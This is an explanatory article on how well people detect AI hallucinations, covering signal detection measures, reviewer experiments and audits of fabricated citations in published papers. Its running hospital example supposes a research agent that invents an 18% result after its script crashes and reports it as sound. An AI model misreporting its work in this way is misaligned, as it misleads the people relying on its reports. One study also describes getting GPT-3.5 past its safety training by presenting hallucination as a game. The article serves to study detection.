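# Why people miss AI hallucinations in finished outputs, and what reasoning traces and source links change

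## What counts as a hallucination and how detection is measured

A large language model is a program trained on a vast body of text to write new text. Some of what it writes is false but as fluent as the rest, and this content is usually called hallucination. The problem is worst for people who use these models for research, because they typically receive a finished answer, report or paper and must decide which parts to believe. Experiments show that reviewers miss a great deal when they do this. Many products now display some of the model's reasoning, many answers link to sources, and research agents (AI systems that search, run code and write up results with little supervision) can leave a log of their work. These aids may help readers tell false content from sound content. They may also just make readers more or less willing to believe what they read. Separating these two effects requires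 some terms and a little arithmetic.

### Hallucination and fabrication

A hallucination is content that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by its sources. In an example from *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), an article states that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but the model's summary states that the regulator rejected it. A fabrication is a hallucination that invents something, such as a paper, a quotation, a number or an experiment. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and each gave a plausible but wrong title.

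*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination as output that conflicts with the user's input ("intrinsic") or with the model's training data ("extrinsic"). Under this definition, whether an answer is true does not determine whether it is a hallucination. In one example, a document states that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars, and a user asks where the Games took place according to the document. The model's answer, Paris, is true but counts as a hallucination because it contradicts the document. In another, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest host. That answer is out of date, but it is not a hallucination because it agrees with the training data.

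The broader definition works better here because someone checking a report cannot look into the training data. Under it, the Tokyo answer counts as a hallucination. Any definition needs a reference for what is true, as *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) argues, and many leave theirs unstated. For a summary, the reference is the document. For a claim about an experiment, it is what happened when someone ran the experiment, or whether anyone ran it. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, found roughly chance-level accuracy at telling AI text from human text across 30 studies, but that is a different task from finding false content, so such results do not show how well people catch errors.

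### What a reviewer may have to go on

In a whole-output check, the reviewer reads and judges a finished answer, report or paper without the record of how it was produced, though other material may come with it. Suppose a hospital asks a research agent whether text-message reminders reduce missed appointments. The agent's analysis script crashes, and the agent makes up a figure. The table shows what a reviewer might see.

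| Material | What it is | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Finished output alone | The text as delivered | "Text reminders cut missed appointments by 18%, in line with an earlier trial." |
| Reasoning trace | The intermediate text a model writes before its answer | "The script stopped with an error, so there is no result. The earlier trial found 15%. Something like 18% would fit." |
| Trace summary | A shortened rewriting of the trace, which many products show in its place | "Compared attendance before and after the reminders and checked the result against earlier research." |
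| Post-hoc explanation | A justification written after the answer exists | "The 18% comes from comparing the six months before the reminders with the six months after." |
| Activity log | The record of what the agent did, including searches, code, runs and results | One search, one article opened, one run of the script ending in an error, no results file, report written |
| Source link | A citation or link attached to a claim so that a reader can check it | A link to the earlier trial, which found a 15% drop at another hospital |

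Here the trace and the log would reveal the fabrication. The summary and the post-hoc explanation would make it look sounder than the bare sentence does, and the link supports only the mention of an earlier trial. The invented trace accurately shows how the answer was produced, but a real one may not. Faithfulness is the degree to which a reasoning trace reflects what actually produced the answer. Surveys such as *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) also use "faithfulness hallucination" for an answer that departs from the user's input, which is a separate matter.

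### Hits, false alarms and precision

A reviewer who checks a text claim by claim either flags each claim as erroneous or leaves it unflagged. The detection rate, H, is the share of erroneous claims that the reviewer flags. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of correct claims that the reviewer flags. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are erroneous.

If an AI-written report has 200 claims, 10 of them fabricated, a reviewer with H = 50% and F = 10% catches 5 fabrications and misses 5. The reviewer also wrongly flags 19 of the 190 sound claims, so only 5 of the 24 flags are right, a precision of 21%. These rates are realistic enough, since experts in *EduPanel* (2026) who checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ratings.

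H alone is a poor measure of skill. A reviewer who flags every claim has an H of 100% and has told nobody anything.

### Better discrimination or more suspicion

Signal detection theory measures a reviewer's ability to tell fabricated claims from sound ones separately from their general tendency to flag claims. It assumes that every claim raises some doubt in the reviewer, who flags any claim that raises doubt above a certain threshold. Fabricated claims raise more doubt on average, but some true claims look odd and some invented ones look ordinary. This can be drawn as two overlapping bell curves on a scale of doubt, with the curve for fabricated claims further to the right. H is the part of the fabricated curve above the threshold and F is the part of the sound curve above it, so lowering the threshold raises both.

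Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z takes a percentage and gives the point on a bell curve that has that percentage of the area to its left. The point is measured from the middle in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. For example, z(50%) is 0 because half the area is to the left of the middle, z(84%) is about 1, and z(10%) is about −1.28.

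The measure d′ (read "d-prime") measures discrimination, or how well a reviewer separates erroneous from sound items, regardless of their general readiness to flag. It is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, and a value of 0 means that the reviewer cannot tell erroneous items from sound ones. The measure c measures response bias, or the reviewer's general readiness to accept or flag items regardless of their quality. It is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the peaks. When flagging counts as the "yes" answer, a positive c means a lean towards accepting and a negative c means a lean towards flagging. Some researchers drop the minus sign from the formula for c, and some studies count "this is accurate" as the "yes" answer, so the sign convention needs checking in each study.

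The reviewer of the 200 claims has a d′ of 0 − (−1.28) = 1.28 and a c of 0.64, which indicates a lean towards accepting claims. If this reviewer hears that AI reports are full of invented figures and becomes more suspicious, but is no better at telling which figures are invented, the threshold drops and d′ stays the same. If H then rises to 80%, F must rise to 33%. The table compares this more suspicious reviewer with one who has become more trusting and one who has learned to discriminate better.

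| Reviewer | H | F | Fabrications caught (of 10) | Sound claims flagged (of 190) | Precision | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 10% | 5 | 19 | 21% | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| More suspicious | 80% | 33% | 8 | 63 | 11% | 1.3 | −0.2 |
| More trusting | 30% | 3.5% | 3 | 7 | 30% | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Better at discriminating | 80% | 10% | 8 | 19 | 30% | 2.1 | 0.2 |

An experiment that reported only H would score the suspicious and discriminating reviewers equally. One that reported only precision would score the trusting and discriminating reviewers equally, even though the trusting reviewer misses seven out of ten fabrications. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) design tests of how well people work with AI. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, they describe the first problem: "A test that scores only hits rewards suspicion." To address it, they place true but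 surprising statements beside the errors and score false alarms as well.

More suspicion can still be the right policy. The suspicious reviewer catches 3 more fabrications than the original one and raises 44 more false alarms. That is a good trade if a missed fabrication does more than about 15 times as much harm as a needless check, which may well be true for a drug dose but is unlikely for a blog post. But it only trades one kind of error for another, and the reviewer is no better at telling which claims are false.

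Confusing a change in response bias with a change in sensitivity leads to the wrong remedy. Stanislaw and Todorov cite factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. The cause is usually a change in response bias, so remedies meant to restore the inspectors' sensitivity would fail. Warnings about AI could also change either one. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), 419 people rated the accuracy of chatbot answers on a five-point scale, and about half of these people were warned that the answers might be inaccurate. If the warning had only made people more suspicious, ratings of all answers should have dropped. Ratings of subtly false answers fell from 3.29 to 3.13, while those of genuine answers stayed at about 4.0. This is some evidence that the warning improved discrimination, though the gain is small.

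The formulas separate d′ from bias only if both curves are bell-shaped and equally wide, which a simple flag-or-accept test cannot verify. They also fail when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. This happens often in tests with few errors, and the common fix is to add half an item to the count of flags and one item to the total before computing each rate. A reviewer who caught all 10 fabrications would then get an H of 10.5/11, or 95%. With only 10 errors, one more catch moves H by about ten percentage points, so small differences between reviewers mean little.

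### Seeded errors

Computing H requires knowing how many errors the output contains, and nobody knows this for ordinary AI output. Experimenters therefore use seeded errors, which they plant themselves so that they can count the misses. Peh and colleagues instructed a model to state a falsehood about the test materials, but it refused in all five runs, so they now use code to insert the errors after the model has replied.

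Planting errors in papers makes H easier to measure than F. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran automated reviewers on them. The best system caught 71 of the errors and made 512 comments, while the worst caught 30 and made 125. The papers also had flaws of their own that nobody had catalogued, so a comment that matched no planted error might have been a false alarm or a real find. Without F, we can't tell how much of the gap between the systems reflects discrimination and how much reflects readiness to flag. The design in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) partly addresses this problem by also giving the reviewers a copy of each paper with no planted errors and spreading the planted errors over three other copies, at most four to a copy. Even the copy with no planted errors may contain an honest mistake from the original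 paper.

A detection rate also depends on how easy the errors are to find. Litvak's first batch of errors was so easy that the models found nearly all of them, and making a harder batch required deleting key sentences as well as altering them. In *EduPanel*, experts caught 29% of planted errors when the AI's rating was off by two points and 55% when it was off by four. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), raters judged that 34% of 50 planted contradictions did not fit the sentences around them, which gives a careful reader a clue that a natural fabrication might not.

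### Why the share of errors matters

Many studies report accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right. If p is the share of erroneous items in the test, then

accuracy = pH + (1 − p)(1 − F)

precision = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

Accuracy and precision both depend on p, the share of claims that are fabricated, which the experimenter chooses. In the report with 200 claims, p is 5% and the reviewer is right about 176 of them, an accuracy of 88%. Someone who accepts every claim unread scores 95%. If half of the 200 claims were fabricated and the reviewer had the same hit rate (H) and false alarm rate (F), accuracy would be 70%, against 50% for accepting everything, and precision would rise from 21% to 83%.

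The suspicious reviewer is less accurate than the original one in the 5% test (67.5% against 88%) but more accurate in the 50% test (73.5% against 70%). An aid that only made reviewers more suspicious would therefore look harmful in one experiment and helpful in the other. Averaging accuracy on erroneous items with accuracy on sound ones removes the influence of p, but it can still hide bias. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports two language models that scored 0.65 and 0.64 on such an average in a test of when to use a software tool, although one rarely used the tool even when it should have and the other used it most of the time, often without need.

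The proportion of errors can also change how reviewers judge each item. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. As cancerous cells became rarer, the students missed a larger share of them and raised fewer false alarms. When one image in ten showed a cancerous cell, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones. A majority vote among seven students missed even more, because each student was wrong about a cancerous cell more than half the time. Sorting cell images is very different from checking claims in a report, and the students knew the proportions in advance. But if readers of AI text behave similarly, an experiment in which half the items are false will overstate the share of fabrications people catch in a report where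 one claim in twenty is false.

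## How much fabricated content reviewers miss

Evidence on how well people check whole outputs comes from controlled tests and from audits of published papers. In the tests, researchers ask people to judge a text with seeded errors and measure what they notice. In the audits, researchers look for references to nonexistent works in papers that have already passed some form of screening. Audits measure what gets past authors, moderators, reviewers and editors, few of whom have the job of checking references.

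### Members of the public reading chatbot answers

*Fakes of Varying Shades*, the warning experiment by Nahar and colleagues, also measured how many hallucinations ordinary readers catch. The researchers ran it in January 2024 with answers from GPT-3.5, which newer models replaced long ago. They took 54 questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and had the model write a genuine, a subtly false and an obviously false answer to each. To get around the model's safety training, they presented the task as a game it would win by hallucinating. One question asked what colour the sun is when seen from space. The genuine answer was white, the subtle fabrication was pale violet, and the obvious one was neon green, described as a "closely guarded secret of space agencies worldwide".

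The participants, all US residents, each rated 18 answers, six of each kind. The median session took just under 16 minutes, including a questionnaire, which left less than a minute per answer. The table shows how often they judged the answers correctly, with the last column calculated from the other two.

| Answers | Warning shown | Judged correctly | Unsure | Judged wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
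| Genuine | No | 72.5% | 18.9% | 8.6% |
| Genuine | Yes | 72.1% | 19.9% | 8.0% |
| Subtly false | No | 25.3% | 24.6% | 50.1% |
| Subtly false | Yes | 31.8% | 22.5% | 45.8% |
| Obviously false | No | 48.4% | 24.3% | 27.3% |
| Obviously false | Yes | 57.4% | 19.9% | 22.7% |

Without a warning, readers flagged 25% of the subtle fabrications and accepted half of them. They flagged fewer than half of the obvious fabrications and 9% of the genuine answers. Someone who guessed would flag true and false answers equally often, so these readers had some ability to tell them apart. For the subtle fabrications, d′, which measures that ability, was about 0.7, and c, which measures bias, was about 1.0, a strong lean towards accepting answers. For the obvious fabrications, d′ was about 1.3. Nahar and colleagues describe this performance as at or below chance, which is too harsh.

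With the warning, d′ rose to about 0.9 for subtle fabrications and 1.6 for obvious ones, if "unsure" is treated as not flagging. If "unsure" counts as a flag, the warning raises d′ by only about 0.1 in both cases, so someone who looks up every doubtful answer gains less from the warning than someone who acts only on firm verdicts. All these values are approximate because they come from rates pooled across participants.

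The warning did not significantly change how often people liked or shared answers. Across both groups, participants clicked "like" on 52% of the subtly false answers. Two thirds of the answers in the experiment were false, a far higher share than in ordinary chatbot use. If people respond to rare errors as the students sorting blood cells did, they would catch an even smaller share of fabrications in practice.

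*Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, used answers that GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 wrote in August 2024. A control group of 191 people, who saw only the question and the answer, rated genuine answers an average of 3.98 out of 5 for accuracy, subtle fabrications 3.66 and obvious ones 3.01. In the earlier study, unwarned readers gave genuine GPT-3.5 answers the same average rating but rated subtle fabrications about 0.7 points lower, compared with 0.3 points lower in the follow-up. This may be because the newer models wrote more convincing falsehoods, such as the statement that swallowed gum can often block the intestines. But the prompts and participants also differed, and average ratings do not show what share of the fabrications people caught.

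### Doctors and other professionals

Tests of professionals are a better guide to expert review than tests of the public, who may lack the knowledge to spot a false answer. Many primary care doctors now use AI to draft replies to patients' online messages, according to Medical Economics. In a 2025 simulation, Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors correct the mistakes in such drafts (summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). Twenty doctors from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area each received 18 patient messages with AI-written drafts, which they could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained errors.

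On average, the doctors failed to correct 66.6% of the four faulty drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four. According to epocrates, 13 to 15 doctors missed each error, so the result does not come from one unusually difficult draft. In a survey, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

In the simulation, an error counted as missed if it remained in the final message, even if the doctor had noticed it. This is a sensible measure of risk to patients, but it may understate what doctors notice. The estimate is also imprecise because it comes from 20 doctors and four faulty drafts. Calculating d′ would also require knowing how often doctors needlessly corrected the 14 sound drafts.

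Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a much larger study of the same task, covering 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their doctors. The researchers also evaluated drafts by Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT by comparing them with real replies. This comparison tests the quality of the drafts, not how well doctors catch mistakes in them.

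The experts who checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos in *EduPanel* had a better detection rate than the doctors, with a d′ of about 1.1. But rating a lesson and answering a patient are too different for a close comparison. There is little other direct evidence from healthcare. The scoping review *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* (2026) included 21 sources, only five of which were empirical studies or model evaluations.

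Related evidence from radiology suggests that experience helps people catch AI errors, but only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% correctly, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%.

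The radiologists could examine the image themselves, whereas someone reading a finished report may have nothing to compare it with. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) tested something closer to checking text, giving radiology trainees written cases with a language model's estimates of cancer risk. Trainees with more advanced training appeared less likely to accept bad advice, but the experiment had only about 20 trainees. Specialists who check the individual claims in a research report are doing a different task from either group.

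### Fabricated citations at an AI conference

Audits of published papers can cover far more text than these experiments because researchers can look up whether a cited work exists. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions in 2025, and three to five expert reviewers read each paper. GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection tools, scanned 4,841 of the accepted papers. Its software flagged citations that it could not verify through web searches, academic databases or the links in the citations, and its staff then checked every flag. They found 100 fabricated citations in 53 papers, or 1.1% of those scanned.

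Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted the 100 citations by their most obvious fault.

| Main fault | Citations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Everything invented | 66 | An article by "John Smith and Jane Doe" that the named journal never published |
| Real and invented details mixed | 27 | The authors of a real 2020 paper, with the wrong title and page numbers |
| Identifier of another work | 4 | A working preprint number that leads to a paper with a different title and authors |
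| Unfilled placeholder | 2 | A paper by "Firstname Lastname and Others" |
| Plausible title for a work that does not exist | 1 | A 2023 article on interpretability credited to a researcher in that field |

These categories overlap, and Ansari did all the sorting alone. Every citation had a secondary fault. In 29 cases this was an identifier belonging to another work, so a reviewer who clicked the link could have found a real paper and assumed the citation was sound. The mixed category includes a real paper cited with the wrong authors and conference, so the number of works that do not exist is somewhat lower than 100.

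GPTZero's staff confirmed each citation as a *probable* hallucination. Their checks reduce false alarms but cannot reveal fabrications that the software didn't flag. Fabricated citations also don't always come directly from a chatbot. One of the 100 also appeared in the first version of a preprint by another team, who later corrected it. Ansari suggests that a language model learned the false reference from that preprint and repeated it.

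*HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found a similar rate at conferences on language technology. The study checked citations from 17,842 papers from 2024 and 2025 against a database, then searched by hand for each work whose title had no close match. About 300 papers, or 1.7%, contained at least one hallucinated reference.

Checking by hand matters because software often misreads reference lists in PDF files. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), researchers withdrew their earlier finding that 17.0% of the citations in a set of AI survey papers could not be resolved. They had found that errors in extracting text from PDFs can produce titles and identifiers that match nothing. An audit that counts every failed match as a fabrication can therefore greatly overstate the number of fabricated citations.

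### The audit of 111 million references

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, dealt with this problem by estimating the total number of fabricated references without deciding which ones were fabricated. They examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post preprints, usually before peer review, and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers.

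The researchers searched for each title in two large catalogues of academic work, allowing for small differences in wording, and matched 95.1% of the references. They then used a language model to remove references to non-academic material, such as news articles, and to correct badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. They searched for these on Google Scholar and accepted a work as real if they found a matching record or at least three papers that cited the same title.

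Some genuine references also remained unmatched, for example because a foreign-language journal was missing from the databases. The researchers therefore used the period before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as a baseline. If 0.3% of references were unmatched before the release and 0.7% afterward, they would attribute the difference, 0.4% of all references, to hallucination. An unmatched reference from the later period would then have a 57% chance of being fabricated (0.4 divided by 0.7).

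By August 2025, an estimated 0.39% of references on arXiv were hallucinated, along with 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. The researchers estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025. This total is approximate because their data ended in August and they projected the rest of the year from a fitted growth curve.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues also had the method checked by hand, as they describe in *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*. Eight students searched the internet, without using language models, for 100 unmatched references from each collection. The share they judged to be fabricated was broadly similar to the share that the baseline method predicted. This supports the estimate but does not measure how many fabrications the method missed.

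The audit probably missed some fabricated references, because it skipped those without a title and because a fabricated title that several papers had copied could pass the Google Scholar test. The method also assumes that ordinary matching errors stayed at their earlier level, so the estimate would be too high if authors began to cite more works that the databases do not cover. The researchers adjusted for changes in the journals and other venues cited, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

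The audit also examined arXiv, where moderators and automated tools screen submissions before they appear. Hallucinated references were several times as common in the 30,981 rejected submissions the researchers obtained as in accepted ones. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of the hallucinated references appeared on the server. Most of the rest were probably stopped as a side effect of rejecting weak papers, since moderators do not usually examine the reference list and may not open the submission at all.

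To study journals, the researchers found the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references. An estimated 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. The other 14.7% may overstate how many reviewers caught, because authors also drop references for other reasons when they revise a paper. On the other hand, the sample includes only papers that were eventually published, so it misses any false references that reviewers noticed in papers that were rejected for good.

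Most affected papers contained only a few fabrications. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10% of references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.1 points. A reviewer who checks a handful of references in such a paper will probably pick only real ones. If 2 of 50 references are fabricated, a reviewer who checks 5 at random has about a 19% chance of picking at least one fabrication.

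### Biomedical papers

Maxim Topaz and colleagues used a stricter test in a May 2026 letter in *The Lancet*, which beSpacific's *Fabricated citations* quotes at length. They scanned 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central's open-access collection from January 2023 to mid-February 2026. Of the papers' 125.6 million references, they examined the 97.1 million that had a PubMed identifier, the number of a record in the main index of biomedical research.

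For each reference, their software compared the cited details with the record under that number. Where the two disagreed, further software and a language model filtered out formatting differences and loosely worded titles. The team then searched for the cited work in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. They counted the reference as an ordinary error if they found the work under a different identifier, and as fabricated if they found it nowhere.

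They identified 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 contained at least one in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. To test the method, three reviewers independently judged 500 entries without seeing the software's verdict. The software's precision was 91%, which suggests that around 360 of the 4,046 references were not fabrications. The reviewers' agreement was 0.71 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, so even people looking for fabrications disagreed about some entries. The test did not measure what share of all fabricated references the software found.

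That rate may be an underestimate. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 0.27% of references in PubMed Central are fabricated. At about 50 references per paper, that implies more than 1,000 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, whereas Topaz and colleagues found 51 per 10,000 in the last quarter of 2025. Much of this roughly twentyfold difference probably arises because Topaz and colleagues examined only references with a PubMed identifier. A nonexistent paper has no identifier, so a reference to it is counted only if it carries another paper's identifier. The *Lancet* figures are therefore good evidence that fabrication is rising, but a poor estimate of how much there is.

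Topaz and colleagues could not determine why the references were false, according to Practical Neurology. Possible causes include careless use of AI, deliberate misconduct and paper mills, which are businesses that produce and sell fake research papers. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the flagged papers were still uncorrected.

### Failing to look and failing to notice

A reviewer can miss a fabricated reference either by not checking it or by checking it and being fooled, and these audits do not separate the two. They therefore do not show that expert reviewers cannot recognise fabricated references, though Ansari comes close to this conclusion when arguing that even specialists in language models could not reliably detect the fabrications at NeurIPS.

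Suppose that each reviewer checks a given reference with probability q and recognises a fabrication, once checked, with probability h. If n reviewers work independently, the probability that the fabrication gets through is

(1 − qh)ⁿ

In the bioRxiv sample, about 85% of hallucinated references survived publication. If each paper had three reviewers and they were responsible for all the removals, qh would be about 5%. That figure fits reviewers who check one reference in twenty and recognise every fabrication they check, but it fits equally well with reviewers who check every reference and recognise only one fabrication in twenty. The overall survival rate for NeurIPS is unknown because the audit covered only accepted papers, so it missed any fabrications that had led to a rejection.

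Other evidence suggests that reviewers miss much fabricated content because they don't check for it. A citation listing "Firstname Lastname" as an author passed peer review at NeurIPS, though anyone could see that the name isn't real. Reviewers mostly judge whether a paper's methods and conclusions are sound, and they are seldom told to look up its references. The same is true of arXiv's moderators. The high survival rates therefore show that fabrications get through the review process, but they are weak evidence of how well people would catch them if given time and told to check.

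Authors could have caught the errors before reviewers saw them. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which language models fabricated between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references they generated. They suggest that authors adopt some of these references without checking them. Hallucinated references were more common in papers by single authors and small teams. This might mean that extra authors catch some of the errors, but larger teams may also use AI differently or know the literature better.

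Looking up a reference catches only the easiest errors to detect, which are citations of works that don't exist. Zhao and colleagues think that citing a real work for a claim it does not make is more common and harder to detect. Finding this error requires reading the source. An invented experiment can be even harder to detect, because a human reader or automated auditor with only the paper cannot check whether anyone ran it.

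## Why a finished text hides its errors from the reader

Readers miss fabrications either because they overlook evidence in the text, such as a conclusion that contradicts the argument before it, or because the text contains no evidence of the error. The hospital example is the second kind. The agent's script crashed, but the report stated that text reminders cut missed appointments by 18%, exactly as it would have if the script had worked and returned that figure. The two kinds of error need different remedies, because reading more carefully will catch more errors of the first kind but can't reveal a failed run that the report leaves out.

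### Errors that leave no evidence in the text

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows why careful reading doesn't help with such errors:

odds after reading = odds before reading × P(text if fabricated) / P(text if sound)

Suppose 1 claim in 20 is fabricated, so the odds that any given claim is fabricated are 1 to 19. If a sentence is five times as likely to appear when its claim is fabricated as when it is sound, reading it raises the odds to 5 to 19, a probability of 21%. If the sentence is equally likely either way, the odds stay at 1 to 19 however long the reader studies it. The reader then can't tell fabricated claims from sound ones (d′ = 0), and a warning about hallucinations could only raise the flagging rate equally for both.

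Expertise can make a fabrication more believable. A specialist who knows that an earlier trial found a 15% drop has more reason than a layperson to believe an invented figure of 18%. Most fabrications probably fit less well than this. An invented figure may clash with a table elsewhere in the report or be implausibly large for the method used.

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compared how well people notice different kinds of error. Each of 800 participants saw one image with a short scenario, a model's moral verdict on it and the model's explanation. Some explanations were sound, and the others contained one type of planted error. Participants flagged 69% of the explanations with a contradiction, 66% of those with an invented detail and only 39% of those with a missing step. They also flagged 15.5% of the sound ones, so d′ was about 1.5 for contradictions, 1.4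 for inventions and 0.7 for omissions. These participants could compare the explanation with the image, which gave them a chance to work out what was missing. Someone reading a report that omits a failed run has nothing similar to check it against, and would probably do worse.

### The steps of a check

Where evidence of an error does exist, in the text or in a source that the reader can look up, the reader still has to find it and use it. This takes four steps: choosing which claims to examine, judging whether they are plausible, looking up the doubtful ones and deciding what to do about them. The error survives if any step fails:

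P(caught) = P(examined) × P(doubted) × P(looked up) × P(acted on)

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. A reader who succeeds at each of the four steps 80% of the time catches only 41% of the errors. If the error is a plain contradiction, the reader doesn't need to look anything up, and the figure rises to 51%. Readers can therefore miss many errors even if they are fairly good at every step.

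### Choosing what to doubt

Readers have learned to look for the kinds of mistakes that people make. Schneier on Security's *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* argues that these habits work poorly on language models. People's errors tend to cluster at the edge of their knowledge, where they will often admit that they don't know the answer. A model's errors are spread more evenly across subjects and come without such admissions, so several correct paragraphs give less assurance about the next one than they would from a human author. This argument is based on general observation, not an experiment.

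One experiment suggests that people check the wrong things. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw a model's answers without any aid were not significantly more likely to check the wrong answers than the right ones. Other groups saw estimates of how uncertain the model was. When the estimate applied to the whole answer, people reported searching the internet for 51% of the wrong answers and 40% of the right ones. When estimates applied to individual relationships stated in the answer, people clicked on links for 20% of the wrong answers and 12% of the right ones. Estimates for single words or parts of words made no significant difference. A useful signal can therefore help readers target their checks, but even with one, participants left many wrong answers unchecked.

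Readers may never check an error that looks ordinary. In *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations*, Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) showed 40 volunteers images with short AI-generated descriptions and gave them 15 seconds to find any word that didn't match. Five people judged each description. For one image, all five caught the false word "cloudless", but only one in five caught the false claim that a boat was made of wood. The median response to the boat took 2.3 of the 15 seconds, so most people seem to have accepted the claim without looking closely at the image.

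### When errors are rare

People also miss more errors when errors are rare, as the students sorting blood cells did. Most of the evidence comes from older research on visual search, such as looking for weapons in baggage X-rays or tumours in medical scans. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, analysed 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They describe experiments in which making targets rarer, with no other change to the task, raised the miss rate from 10% to 30–40%.

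A leading explanation is that when targets are rare, people require more evidence before calling something a target and give up searching sooner. Most of the change in performance comes from response bias, while the ability to tell targets from non-targets changes little. Experts are also affected. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, clinicians found some cancers when 50% of cases were cancerous but missed the same cancers when only 1% were. Lack of motivation is an unlikely explanation, because the rare cancers were mixed into what appeared to be real patients' scans, while the 50% condition was plainly a laboratory test.

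Precision is also low when errors are rare. *HALLMARK* (2026) calculated it for automated citation checkers, assuming that 1–5% of references are hallucinated. Even for a checker that flagged references sparingly, only about one flag in four was correct. Readers whose doubts usually prove groundless have good reason to doubt less, but they will then miss more fabrications.

How strongly rarity affects readers of AI text is uncertain. Caruso and colleagues review several experiments in which the effect appeared only when people learned after each decision whether they had been right. Someone who accepts a false claim in a report usually gets no such feedback, which might weaken the effect. But a reader who looks up ten claims and finds them all sound has received some feedback, and may stop checking.

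The closest evidence from generative AI is about how much people rely on it, not whether they notice its errors. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues had 577 people work with a diagram-generating AI whose error rate was set at 10%, 30% or 50%. People who saw more errors used the AI less. A system that is usually right will therefore tend to keep its users' trust even when it is wrong.

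### Judging plausibility from the wording

When readers examine a claim, the style of the text can affect how plausible they find it. Experiments with language-model output show this most clearly for expressions of certainty and for length.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) asked people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was correct, given its explanation. The questions were hard for non-specialists, and the models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now well outdated. The researchers measured discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The 122 people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60. If the ratings for correct and wrong answers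 follow bell curves of the same width, this corresponds to a d′ of only about 0.3. The models' internal probabilities scored much better, at 0.75 to 0.78, but the explanations did not convey this information to readers.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations for another 179 people. People rated answers higher when they began "I am sure" rather than "I am not sure", and when the explanations were longer. But people were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations (discrimination of 0.54) than when they saw only the answer and its certainty (0.57).

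How certain an answer sounds could be useful if it matched the model's chance of being right. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the ratings of explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. Those ratings better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but people's own answers did not become more accurate.

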